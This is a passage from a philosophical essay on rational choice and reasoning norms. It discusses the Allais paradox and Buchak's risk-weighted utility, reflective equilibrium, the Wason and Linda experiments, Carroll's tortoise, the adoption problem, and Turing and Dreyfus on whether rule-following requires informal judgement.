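$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

If she prefers D to C, then

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

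The two results contradict each other. The table shows how the choices violate the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

Savage himself at first preferred A and D, in a version with smaller prizes. He then arranged the gambles in a table like this one and asked what he would want if he knew that the winning ticket was among the first eleven. He would want the certain prize, so he switched from D to C in the second problem, and in 1954 he described the switch as correcting an error.

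Buchak keeps the common choices and changes the theory. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that besides credences and utilities, a person has an attitude to risk, which a function $r$ represents. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by $r$ of the chance of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$, which reduces a 99% chance to about 98% but a 10% chance to 1%. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, gamble B is worth

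$$0 + r(0.99)\times(1-0) + r(0.10)\times(2-1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.$$

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected utility | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Buchak's formula with $r(p) = p^2$ | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 | 0.02 |

The same woman with the same utilities now prefers both A and D.

A defender of expected utility could accept her choices by distinguishing outcomes more finely, as with Broome's Maurice. Winning nothing may feel worse if she regrets turning down a certain million than it would in the second problem, where she had no certain million to turn down. But if she would feel no such regret, and simply cares about how a gamble spreads its prizes, she still violates the axiom.

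Another strategy is to look for a drawback in the common choices that the woman herself would recognise. Buchak reports a 1988 result by Peter Wakker that purports to show that anyone who violates one of the axioms will avoid some free information. Suppose the woman can find out, before choosing between A and B, whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million either way. If it is, she will choose between a certain million, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of five million, which her formula values at $(10/11)^2 \times 2 \approx 1.65$, so she would take the chance. Finding out first therefore amounts to choosing B, worth 0.9901. Choosing A without finding out is worth 1, so she would rather not know.

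Many decision theorists think this is absurd. Buchak has defended it, arguing that evidence can mislead and that someone who cares about risk may reasonably care about that risk too. Both sides agree on the mathematics. The argument is useful because it shows the woman a consequence of her preferences that she may not have noticed, but she still has to judge whether the consequence is bad enough to give them up.

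### Reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a method that allows both changing a choice to fit a principle, as Savage did, and changing a principle to fit choices, as Buchak did. He argued that the rules of deductive logic are justified if they agree with the particular inferences people accept. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman granted that this is circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous and that agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed. John Rawls applied the method to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

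Goodman's method describes well what Savage and Buchak did, but it doesn't settle their disagreement. When a choice conflicted with an axiom, Savage was more willing to give up the choice and Buchak the axiom. Both could bring their principles and judgements into agreement. Deciding which of them was right requires a view about how firmly to hold each kind of judgement, and the method takes that firmness as given.

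Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a more serious objection in 1980, that a bad rule of inference can seem to pass Goodman's test. Many gamblers expect black after a long run of reds at roulette, and many of them also accept the general rule, when someone states it, that a result becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. A nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée even taught a version of this rule for dice. The rule agrees with the gamblers' particular inferences, as the test requires, but it is a bad rule because a fair wheel is just as likely to land on black after ten reds as after ten blacks.

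Defenders of the method replied that principles must also fit a person's other beliefs, including her scientific theories. Philosophers call this wide reflective equilibrium. A gambler who recorded thousands of spins would find that black comes up no more often after a run of reds. She presumably accepts such records as a guide to the chances, so she would have a reason to drop her rule about runs.

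This reply works well for actual gamblers, who mostly have better rules that can correct the bad one, but it fails for someone whose other rules are just as bad. Stich later argued that almost any set of rules could logically be in reflective equilibrium for some thinker. A defender must therefore either accept that very strange rules would be justified for a very strange thinker or require something more than equilibrium. Stich and Nisbett considered relying on experts' equilibrium instead of the gambler's own, but the gambler would then need a way to choose experts, and Coppée would have looked like an expert.

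### The regress of justification

A person can justify a belief by citing a rule, but someone can then ask what justifies the rule. If the same question can be asked of every answer, then, as ancient sceptics argued, the chain of justifications must go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at something unjustified. None of these options looks attractive, and if we may stop at one unjustified assumption, it is hard to see why we may not stop at any other.

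In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks why he believes the Sun will rise tomorrow. He can cite past sunrises, then the laws of physics, then Occam's razor, but the razor's past success can't justify trusting it tomorrow.

Probability theory does not remove the difficulty. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she thinks the urn's maker chose a fixed chance of red at random between 0 and 1, her credence that the next ball will be red should be 4/11. But if she thinks the urn began with ten balls of each colour, and she has not put any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red and her credence should be 7/11. She conditionalizes correctly in both cases, and the difference comes from her initial credences, as with the black ravens.

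Yudkowsky proposes treating a question such as "should I trust Occam's razor?" like any other deep question, rather than stopping at an unquestionable assumption. He would ask how well the razor has worked and whether the universe seems to be one in which it would work. He has to answer with his current standards, because he has no others. Even if he handed the question to a computer, trusting the computer would be his own decision. If one of his principles fails, he should replace it and then examine everything again with the improved set.

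He distinguishes this from plain circular reasoning with the example of a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The first claim implies the second, but nothing about how the words got there gives us a reason to expect them to match the weight of an atom. We do have a reason to trust how human brains learn from experience, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that learned nothing useful from it.

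One way to test whether this kind of circle is harmless is to imagine people who expect the opposite of whatever has usually happened. After drawing three red balls and six white ones from an urn, they would expect red next. That would be sensible if the urn were running out of white balls, but they reason this way about everything. Yudkowsky imagines asking such people why they keep using a method that never works, and they reply that it has never worked for them before. By their own standard this is an excellent reason, so they can justify their method by using it. The history of natural selection would not persuade them either, since they would expect whatever has helped creatures survive so far to start killing them.

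Passing its own test doesn't make a standard good, but failing is more informative. If predictions based on the past kept going wrong, then by ordinary inductive reasoning we should trust them less. Yudkowsky observes that religious believers who lose their faith do so without first emptying their minds. While they still believe, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that a doctrine makes little sense even on their own premises.

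This circularity is therefore harmless for someone who wants to improve the standards she has, but it doesn't help someone who doubts all of them at once. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and does not expect to find an argument that would persuade a mind with no starting point, any more than one that would persuade a rock.

Someone who maximises expected utility could use expected utility to decide which theory to follow, and someone with Buchak's attitude to risk could use Buchak's formula. Each would probably endorse their own theory, at least if nobody was rewarding people for following a different one, so these endorsements don't favour either theory. Similarly, each side in Newcomb's problem does better by its own comparison. If Yudkowsky is right that every principle stays open to criticism from the others, no single theory is an ultimate standard, though the whole changing collection of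 a person's standards might be.

### Wason's selection task

Psychologists face the same problem when they decide which answers in an experiment count as mistakes. In 1966 Peter Wason described a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

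Only a vowel paired with an odd number would refute the rule. The E might have an odd number on the back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so a participant should turn over those two. Nothing on the back of the K or the 2 could refute the rule. In early experiments on this task with a total of 128 participants, 59 chose the E and the 2, 42 chose only the E, and 5 chose the E and the 7. *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (Elqayam and Evans, 2011) puts the usual rate of correct answers at about 10%. Wason concluded that people look for cases that agree with a rule and neglect those that could refute it.

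Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that most participants in the Wason selection task were inquiring sensibly. On their account, as Crupi and Calzavarini explain in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* (2023), participants treat the four cards as a sample from a larger deck and want to know whether the rule holds for that deck, so they choose the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty most.

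As a simplified example, suppose a participant considers two possibilities equally likely, that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. She starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. The table shows how many bits she should expect each card to remove, assuming 22% of the cards in the deck have vowels.

| card | 27% of numbers are even | 50% of numbers are even |
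|---|---|---|
| E | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| K | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the middle column, the order is E, 2, 7, K, the same order as how often people choose them in experiments. The 2 is useful because when even numbers are rare, most of them will be paired with vowels if the rule holds. She would put the probability of a vowel on its back at 81% if the rule is true and 22% if it isn't. A vowel on the back of the 7 would refute the rule, but there will probably be a consonant there whether or not the rule is true, and she would learn little from that.

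The last column shows that the result depends on even numbers being rare. If half the numbers are even, as one might expect, the 7 is three times as useful as the 2, and most participants again choose badly. Oaksford and Chater can reply that people apply a habit suited to everyday rules such as "ravens are black", where most things are neither ravens nor black. But Crupi and Calzavarini point out that people's choices in the task helped to determine the rarity assumption. Those choices are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

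Experiments that vary how common the two features are test the theory better, but their results are mixed. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reported in 1999 that participants' choices did not change as the theory predicted. Oaksford and Moyra Wakefield found in 2003 that choices did change as predicted when participants learned the frequencies by seeing cards one at a time. In 2018 Marco Ragni and colleagues analysed 228 experiments and found that whether a person chooses one card depends on which others they choose. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which people choose each card for its own usefulness.

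Even if the theory had predicted every choice, that would show only that people select cards as if they were sampling from a deck. Whether they should depends on what the experimenter asked. If the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, the 2 is not worth turning over, whatever one assumes about rarity.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem leaves less room for a dispute about the norm. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants have to say which is more probable:

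- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 85% of 142 students judged a woman described to them more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this judgment violates the probability axioms. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

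The error might be excused if participants take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", or "probable" to mean something like "plausible given the description". To discourage the second reading, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would rather bet on. The rate of errors fell, but 56% still bet on the conjunction. The psychologist Vittorio Girotto, in a commentary on Elqayam and Evans, uses bets like this to argue that some thinking really is mistaken. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, a bet on the conjunction loses while a bet on "bank teller" wins, so people who want to win and bet on the conjunction have chosen badly by their own aims.

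Bayesian methods can still help explain the error. Crupi and Calzavarini describe a theory that people confuse how probable a statement is with how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose that before reading the description, someone gives "bank teller" a credence of 0.05 and "feminist bank teller" 0.01, and afterwards gives them 0.02 and 0.018. The description has lowered her credence in the first statement and raised it in the second, although the second is still less probable.

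This theory predicts that fewer people will commit the fallacy with "bank teller who owns a pair of black shoes" than with "feminist bank teller", even though most people think Linda is more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist. The reason is that her description supports only her being a feminist. Katya Tentori and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 2013. The theory uses probability both to explain the participants' answers and to classify them as errors, so a psychologist can use a formal model to describe how people think without concluding that they are rational.

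### From how people reason to how they ought to reason

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could not show people to be fundamentally irrational. Wesley Buckwalter and Stich, in another commentary on Elqayam and Evans, set out his argument, which builds on Goodman's method and an analogy with grammar:

1. To find out which rules of reasoning people have, psychologists collect the inferences people accept and look for the simplest rules that capture most of them.
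2. To find out which rules people ought to follow, philosophers using Goodman's method do the same thing.
3. So the rules people have and the rules they ought to follow must coincide.

On this view, people's mistakes come from inattention or limited memory, as when a fluent speaker gets lost in a long sentence, and the rules themselves cannot be criticized.

The gamblers' rule is an obvious counterexample, if people really have it as a rule. Buckwalter and Stich report that the objection from bad rules had little success because nobody had shown that people could differ significantly in the rules they reason by. They think psychology has since made such differences more plausible. Many psychologists now distinguish a fast, automatic kind of thinking from a slow, deliberate kind. If each kind has its own rules, and people learn many of the deliberate ones from their teachers and culture, then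 different people probably have different rules, and it is very hard to believe that everyone's are faultless.

Elqayam and Evans, both psychologists, object more broadly to choosing norms by looking at how people reason. Most reasoning tasks have several candidate norms, which for the selection task include classical logic, probability theory and decision theory. Experiments can help to decide between descriptions of how people reason, but Elqayam and Evans deny that experiments can decide which norm is correct, since that would derive an "ought" from an "is". On their reconstruction, Oaksford and Chater infer that probability theory is the right norm from the facts that people's reasoning roughly follows it and that this reasoning helps them succeed.

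Keith Stanovich and Richard West had also inferred a norm from people's choices, but a different one. People with higher cognitive ability more often chose the E and the 7, and Stanovich took this as evidence that logic was the right norm for the task. He and West relied on an able minority of 10 to 20%, while the other pair of researchers relied on the majority. Anyone choosing between these two groups must already have decided whose reasoning counts. Stanovich drew on an idea of Paul Slovic and Tversky's, that people are more likely to accept a sound principle the better they understand it. But when Slovic and Tversky gave people clear arguments for and against Savage's axiom in 1974, most of those who had made the Allais choices did not change them, so the result doesn't favour the axiom if greater understanding is the test.

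Elqayam and Evans accept an "ought" when it is advice about how to reach a given goal, such as "you must take the second exit from the roundabout". They also accept that anyone treating compulsive gamblers needs a standard of good reasoning. But they want basic research to give up unconditional evaluations, such as "poverty should not exist". Psychologists could then keep formal theories as descriptions, just as linguists describe the double negatives of African American English without calling them bad grammar.

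Several commentators replied that the charge is misplaced. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn argues that logic and probability theory have independent justifications, such as Dutch book arguments, and that experiments only help researchers find out which problem participants are trying to solve. In an example from Theodora Achourioti and colleagues, the classical test of validity, which considers every interpretation of the premises, suits someone arguing against an opponent, while a cooperative reader looks for the one situation the author has in mind. Experimenters can't tell whether a participant has made a mistake unless they know which of these she is doing.

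Hahn's reply is a good defence of using norms to interpret behaviour. It does not fit everything Oaksford and Chater wrote, since in 2007 they said that the formal standards appropriate for explaining behaviour are "not prior to" the explanation of the data. It also relies on independent justifications for the norms, such as Dutch book arguments, which need premises about bets and coherence that a sceptic can reject.

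Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels reply that Elqayam and Evans consider only norms that hold whatever a person's goals are. Reliabilism instead defines good reasoning as whatever tends to produce true beliefs and avoid false ones. Researchers could then test a method by counting its successes. They would not be inferring an "ought" from an "is" alone, because the aim of having true beliefs supplies the "ought". Elqayam and Evans could accept such norms as advice about reaching a goal. But counting successes can't establish that true belief is the right goal, or how to weigh gaining a truth against avoiding an error.

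Appeals to a norm can also distort descriptions of behaviour. Crupi and Calzavarini find that when two theories fit the same data, some Bayesian psychologists prefer the Bayesian one partly because it represents people's behaviour as rational. This inference from "ought" to "is" would be reasonable only if the psychologists already had grounds for thinking that people are rational in the task, which is often the question being studied.

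The philosopher Igor Douven defends a more limited role for evidence about how people reason. Suppose someone learns that if it keeps raining, a football match will be cancelled. Should this change her credence that it will keep raining? People have clear intuitions about many such cases, but philosophers have no agreed rule for how learning "if A, then B" should change someone's credences. Douven suggests that studying how people respond could help to find one. He treats their responses as evidence about the norm, not as what makes it correct, so he avoids Cohen's conclusion that the rules people have are beyond criticism. But this approach works only if people are fairly good at this kind of reasoning, which a survey of their answers can't establish.

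## Whether every agent needs informal judgement

Before marking an answer to the selection task as right or wrong, a psychologist has to decide which problem the participant was trying to solve, and she can't get that decision from logic or from probability theory. Some philosophers think that everyone who uses a formal theory is in her position. Their argument runs:

1. A formal theory is general. To use it, an agent has to treat a particular situation as an instance of the theory.
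2. The theory does not determine which situations are its instances.
3. The agent can add a rule for applying the theory, but that rule is general too, so she also has to apply it.
4. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before acting.
5. So anyone who uses a formal theory must at some point apply a rule without a further rule to guide her, and for this she needs a competence that the theory does not contain.

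The competence in step 5 is informal judgement. If the argument is sound, even an agent with a perfect memory who never miscalculates needs it.

The argument goes back to Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which says that logic cannot teach people how to tell whether something falls under a rule, because the instruction would be another rule and applying it would again take judgement. He thought judgement was a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Govier quotes this passage in *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument*, a chapter from the 1980s, and adds examples. Someone who follows the rule that one should not assert and deny the same thing must still decide whether a friend has contradicted himself when he looks out at a faint mist and says "it's raining and it's not". Similarly, one raindrop and another make a single larger raindrop, but nobody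 thinks this refutes arithmetic, because we don't apply addition to things that merge. We could adopt a rule to add only discrete things, but then we would have to judge which things are discrete.

Ludwig Wittgenstein found the same gap in a rule that seems to require no judgement. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on as before. His teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand any explanation in the same way. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of following a rule without interpreting it, and he looked for it in training and shared custom. That explains how people can stop asking for further rules, but it doesn't obviously justify where they stop, since a community could train its members to reason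 badly.

### Carroll's tortoise

Someone can be sure that a rule fits the case in front of her and still face a regress when she tries to draw a conclusion. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
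- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C as a third premise, but he can still accept A, B and C without accepting Z. Achilles then asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have written down 1,001 steps, and the tortoise says there are several million to come.

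The tortoise has plenty of true beliefs, but he never moves from them to Z, and giving him another belief doesn't change that. Williamson says in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory* that a rule of inference corresponds psychologically to a pattern of transitions between beliefs, not to a belief. Standard axiom systems contain at least one rule of inference as well as axioms, because without a rule nobody could derive anything except the axioms.

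According to Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch took the story to show that no list of stated rules can fully capture a human activity. Carroll's regress doesn't establish that much. Govier points out that an observer, or the same person at another time, can state any rule that someone is using. But nobody can include every rule she is using in an argument among that argument's premises.

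### The adoption problem

Saul Kripke used Carroll's story against W. V. Quine's view that people can revise logic as they revise a scientific theory. His immediate target was Hilary Putnam, who had proposed in 1968 that physicists adopt a non-classical "quantum logic" to solve problems in quantum mechanics. In *The Question of Logic* (2024), based on a 1974 lecture, Kripke argues that the idea of adopting a logic in this way is incoherent.

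Suppose a woman cannot see that a universal statement implies each of its instances. She believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but she says she doesn't know whether it is black. A teacher tells her that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and she believes him. To use this, she has to infer from it that "all ravens are black" implies its instances. She can't, because that inference also goes from a universal statement to one of its instances.

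Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, she says that adopting a principle means accepting it and, because of that, developing a practice of inferring in accordance with it. She claims that nobody can adopt certain basic principles, because anyone who doesn't already infer in accordance with them can't start doing so by accepting them, and anyone who does has no need to adopt them.

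Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, restate the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- *Rationality.* To adopt a principle rationally, a person who could not infer in accordance with it must begin to do so in virtue of accepting it.
- *Inference dependence.* She can do that only by first using the principle as a premise, in an inference that then enables her to make the inferences it covers.
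- *Fundamentality.* For some principles, that first inference is an instance of the principle itself.
- *Logical choice.* People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inferring as a skill. On their view, as Fairbank and Hlobil report it, a coach could teach the woman the skill by telling her what to infer and when, until she can do it unaided. This gives up the first claim, because coaching, rather than belief in the principle, changes her practice. Williamson also relies on dispositions to infer, which he thinks people can change in response to evidence, though not at will. When he was a student at Oxford, some of his contemporaries seemed to have switched to intuitionistic logic, and he believed they had.

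Others reject fundamentality. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) hold that the adoption problem does not affect any significant revision of logic. They argue that adopting a formal principle requires only the ability to substitute words into a pattern and reason from an "if", which anyone who speaks a language already has. Suki Finn accepts the problem and gives up the idea that we can choose our logic, but only for modus ponens and universal instantiation, the principle in the raven case. Boghossian and Wright, in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), think one can resist Kripke's assumptions, but they defend a different adoption problem for a significant class of basic principles. They argue that, for some logical words, nobody can state how to reason with them without using them.

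The raven case may seem impossible, since a woman who can't make this inference presumably doesn't understand "all". Padró answers that the same problem then arises about meaning. If understanding "all" includes being able to make the inference, the woman still can't acquire that ability by accepting a sentence that contains the word.

The adoption problem does not make logic immune to revision, as Fiore (2022) argues in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*. Fairbank and Hlobil note that the problem concerns only the adoption of new principles. A classical logician who stops inferring A from "not not-A" is dropping a rule, and she doesn't need the rule to drop it.

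All these philosophers can accept step 5 of the argument from applying rules. Whether the woman learned her ability from a coach, got it from knowing a language, or always had it, she doesn't exercise it by consulting a statement of the rule. The philosophers disagree about whether she could acquire it *rationally*, which matters for Quine's picture of logic but not for whether agents need the ability.

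### Wet streets

An example from Govier shows how much someone has to decide before she can apply any formal theory. A speaker says that if it's raining, the streets are wet, and continues, "The streets are awfully wet, so I guess it has been raining." A reader who takes this as a deduction will call it a fallacy, because wet streets can have other causes. But it may be perfectly good if she takes it as an inference to the best explanation.

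The speaker's words give the reader some clues. "I guess" suggests that the speaker isn't certain of the conclusion, and "awfully" suggests more water than a street cleaner would leave. But a reader who finds a textbook fallacy here has already ignored the difference between "it's raining" and "it has been raining". She can't tell from the rules for classifying deductions whether that difference matters.

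A Bayesian might say that we don't have to choose a theory, since probability theory covers both readings. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.3 that it has rained and is sure that rain would have made the streets wet. If she thinks dry weather leaves them wet only 10% of the time, her credence in rain after seeing them should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81.$$

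In a city that washes its streets on nine days out of ten, the same calculation gives rain a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.81. The calculation is useful because it shows exactly which fact about the city makes the argument good or bad. But the listener had to think of street washing before she could give it a probability, and she had to decide that the speaker wanted to know how likely rain was. If he had been answering an exam question about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, 0.81 would have been the wrong kind of answer.

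Govier finds the same preparatory work in John Locke's argument about the syllogism, Aristotle's form of deduction. Locke argued that if the syllogism were the only proper instrument of knowledge, nobody before Aristotle could have known anything by reason. He added that God had not been so sparing as to make people merely two-legged creatures and leave it to Aristotle to make them rational. A computer can check the pattern "if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P", but first a reader has to see that Locke's joke about God means "not Q".

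The right form for a sentence can even depend on the argument it appears in. In "Peter is sad; Joe is sad; therefore Peter and Joe are sad", we can replace each premise with a single letter, because the argument's validity doesn't depend on the premises' internal structure. If the conclusion is "therefore at least two people are sad", we have to show that both premises attribute the same property, and add that Peter and Joe are different people.

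### Savage's omelette

Decision theory requires similar preparation, since someone has to list the states and outcomes before anyone can calculate an expected utility. Savage called the simplified problem that results a small world. In his best-known example, from 1954, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With invented probabilities and utilities, her problem might look like this:

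| | sixth egg good (0.9) | sixth egg rotten (0.1) | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| into the bowl | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| into the saucer | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| throw it away | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |

Using the saucer lowers her utility by one unit because she has to wash it. She should use the bowl. But suppose she then remembers that when she breaks a good egg, a piece of shell sometimes falls in. She can easily pick it out of a saucer, but not out of a bowl with five other eggs in it.

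| | good, no shell (0.8) | good, shell falls in (0.1) | rotten (0.1) | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into the bowl | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| into the saucer | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| throw it away | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |

Now she should use the saucer. Her credence that the egg is good is still 0.9, and both tables satisfy every axiom.

A defender of the theory can say that the smaller table contained a mistake. Breaking a good egg into the bowl should have had a utility of about 9.56, the average of 10 and 6 weighted by how often shell falls in. With that number, the smaller table gives 8.6 for the bowl, the same as the larger one. This is correct, but the cook could find the number only by thinking about shell, and by then she no longer needs the smaller table.

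An agent could treat the choice of a decision table as another decision problem, but she would then have to list that problem's states and outcomes too. Savage wrote that he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds. He suspected that the selection was a matter of judgement and experience for which nobody could state complete and precise principles.

This regress affects expected utility more as a procedure than as a criterion. One could say that the right act is the one that comes out best in the grand-world problem, whether or not anyone can write that problem down. The complete description would include the shell without anyone having to remember it. But somebody would still have to decide when two outcomes count as the same, as Broome's example of Maurice showed.

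### Turing on rules of conduct

The main objection to the argument is that computers follow rules without informal judgement. A Turing machine that adds a stroke to its tape moves right whenever it scans a stroke, and it doesn't need a second rule for recognising strokes. Govier quotes the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who made the same point about people: "Since they are physical entities, our brains run without being told how to run." If a computer can be an agent, it seems that an agent could be entirely formal.

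Turing (1950) discussed a version of the argument from applying rules when he considered whether machines can think. He agreed that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping may be safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later. Some people conclude from this that humans are not machines, and Turing reconstructed their reasoning roughly as follows: if each person had a complete set of rules for regulating his life, he would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules; so people are not machines. This is invalid in the same way as arguing that all ravens are black and this cat is not a raven, so this cat is not black.

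Turing thought the argument appeals to people because they confuse two kinds of rule. *Rules of conduct* are precepts that a person can consciously act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is much stronger if it is about laws of behaviour, because such laws do govern every machine. But then we have no good reason to accept the premise that there are no complete laws of human behaviour. We can find such laws only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough.

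Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to a number they had not yet tried. The program followed exact rules, but an observer would have found no sign of them. Failing to see rules in how people behave is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

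Turing applied a similar distinction to learning. He held that the rules of operation, which completely determine how a machine will react to whatever happens to it, stay fixed, while the rules that change in learning are of a "less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. This was his answer to the apparent paradox of a machine changing its own rules. Some of the changeable rules would guide the machine's use of logic. A logical system permits a very large number of steps at each stage of a proof, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both reason soundly. Turing therefore agreed that the rules of logic leave this choice open. He thought a machine could make it by following other precepts, such as not using a method when another has turned out to be quicker, and that it might discover some of these for itself by induction.

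### The two levels

We can now ask whether the argument from applying rules succeeds for the rules a system's mechanism obeys, and whether it succeeds for those an agent represents and uses.

The argument fails at step 3 when applied to an agent's mechanism, because that step assumes that an agent has to understand each rule and recognise a case of it. A circuit changes state when the voltage changes, without having to understand anything. So neither Kant's regress nor Carroll's is a reason to think that an agent's mechanism can't be formal throughout.

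The argument succeeds for the rules an agent represents. Suppose a program that advises the cook stores the formula for expected utility and applies it to a table that another part of the program builds from a description of the kitchen. The programmers could also store explicit rules for building the table, but some routine would then have to read those rules and act on them. Even a program that contained a complete listing of its own code would not run by consulting it. A proof program that had modus ponens only as another stored sentence would be stuck in the same way as the tortoise.

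Informal judgement is reasoning without applying explicitly stated rules, so such a program relies on it even though each of its steps is mechanical. The conclusion is therefore more modest than it first appeared. All agents that use formal theories depend on abilities they exercise without following stated rules, but these abilities need not be mysterious, and other people may be able to describe them exactly.

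The objection from computers also gives formal theories less support than it seems to. A program that always bets on black after a run of reds follows formal rules, and so does one that bets at random using a pseudorandom number generator. These rules describe what the programs do without setting a standard for betting well, and nobody would defend the gamblers' rule by pointing out that a computer can follow it. So the fact that reasoners could be computers isn't enough to show that a formal theory is the ultimate standard for reasoning. Equally, the fact that all users of a theory need informal judgement doesn't make that judgement the ultimate standard, because a theory could still be the right criterion for assessing the judgement.

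It can be hard to tell which level a formal theory describes. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* discusses a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she switches to the Xi'an noodles. In one model of such reversals, the diner has a stable ranking of the dishes but only unreliable access to it, and seeing an inferior noodle dish gives her a hint that she values the Xi'an noodles highly. In a rival model, no stored ranking lies behind her impressions. Her preferences are her dispositions to have those impressions, and they are more complicated than a fixed ranking.

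Aronowitz adjusts the two models so that their mathematics is identical. They predict the same choices but differ in which part of the diner, if any, satisfies the axioms. A Galton box shows that the second model doesn't need a stored ranking for the impressions to come from. Balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up at the bottom in roughly a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve. In the same way, an agent's choices could fit expected utility theory perfectly without the agent using the theory.

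### Dreyfus's case and Govier's second thoughts

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against attempts to build intelligence out of explicit rules. In a passage that Govier quotes, he observes that people do not seem to themselves or to others to follow strict rules. They take in a situation as a whole, distinguish what is essential from what isn't, compare cases with familiar examples, and rely on a shared sense of what is going on. Dreyfus admitted that unconscious rules might produce all this, but he thought the philosophical thesis that *all* behaviour must follow from a set of instructions leads to a regress of rules for applying rules.

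The regress is a good objection to that thesis if an agent has to interpret its instructions. It doesn't affect the claim that a brain or a computer obeys exact laws, which Turing thought nobody could rule out. Dreyfus's observations about how people think are better evidence against one method of building intelligent machines, in which programmers write down the relevant facts and rules, than against intelligent machines in general.

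Govier tried to close this gap by examining an argument that reason can be mechanised:

1. If people do something intelligently, some set of rules describes how they do it or how they should do it.
2. Someone can state those rules.
3. If someone can state the rules, someone can formalise them.
4. Once the rules are formal, a machine could in principle follow them.
5. So a machine could in principle do whatever people do intelligently.

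She objected that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "rule". Almost no strict rules hold outside formal systems, so the first premise is plausible only if it includes rules that hold other things being equal. Her example is the rule that weakened people who have not had smallpox shots will catch smallpox if exposed. A person with judgement can tell when other things are not equal. She thought that someone formalising the rule would have to list all the exceptions, and that nobody can foresee them all.

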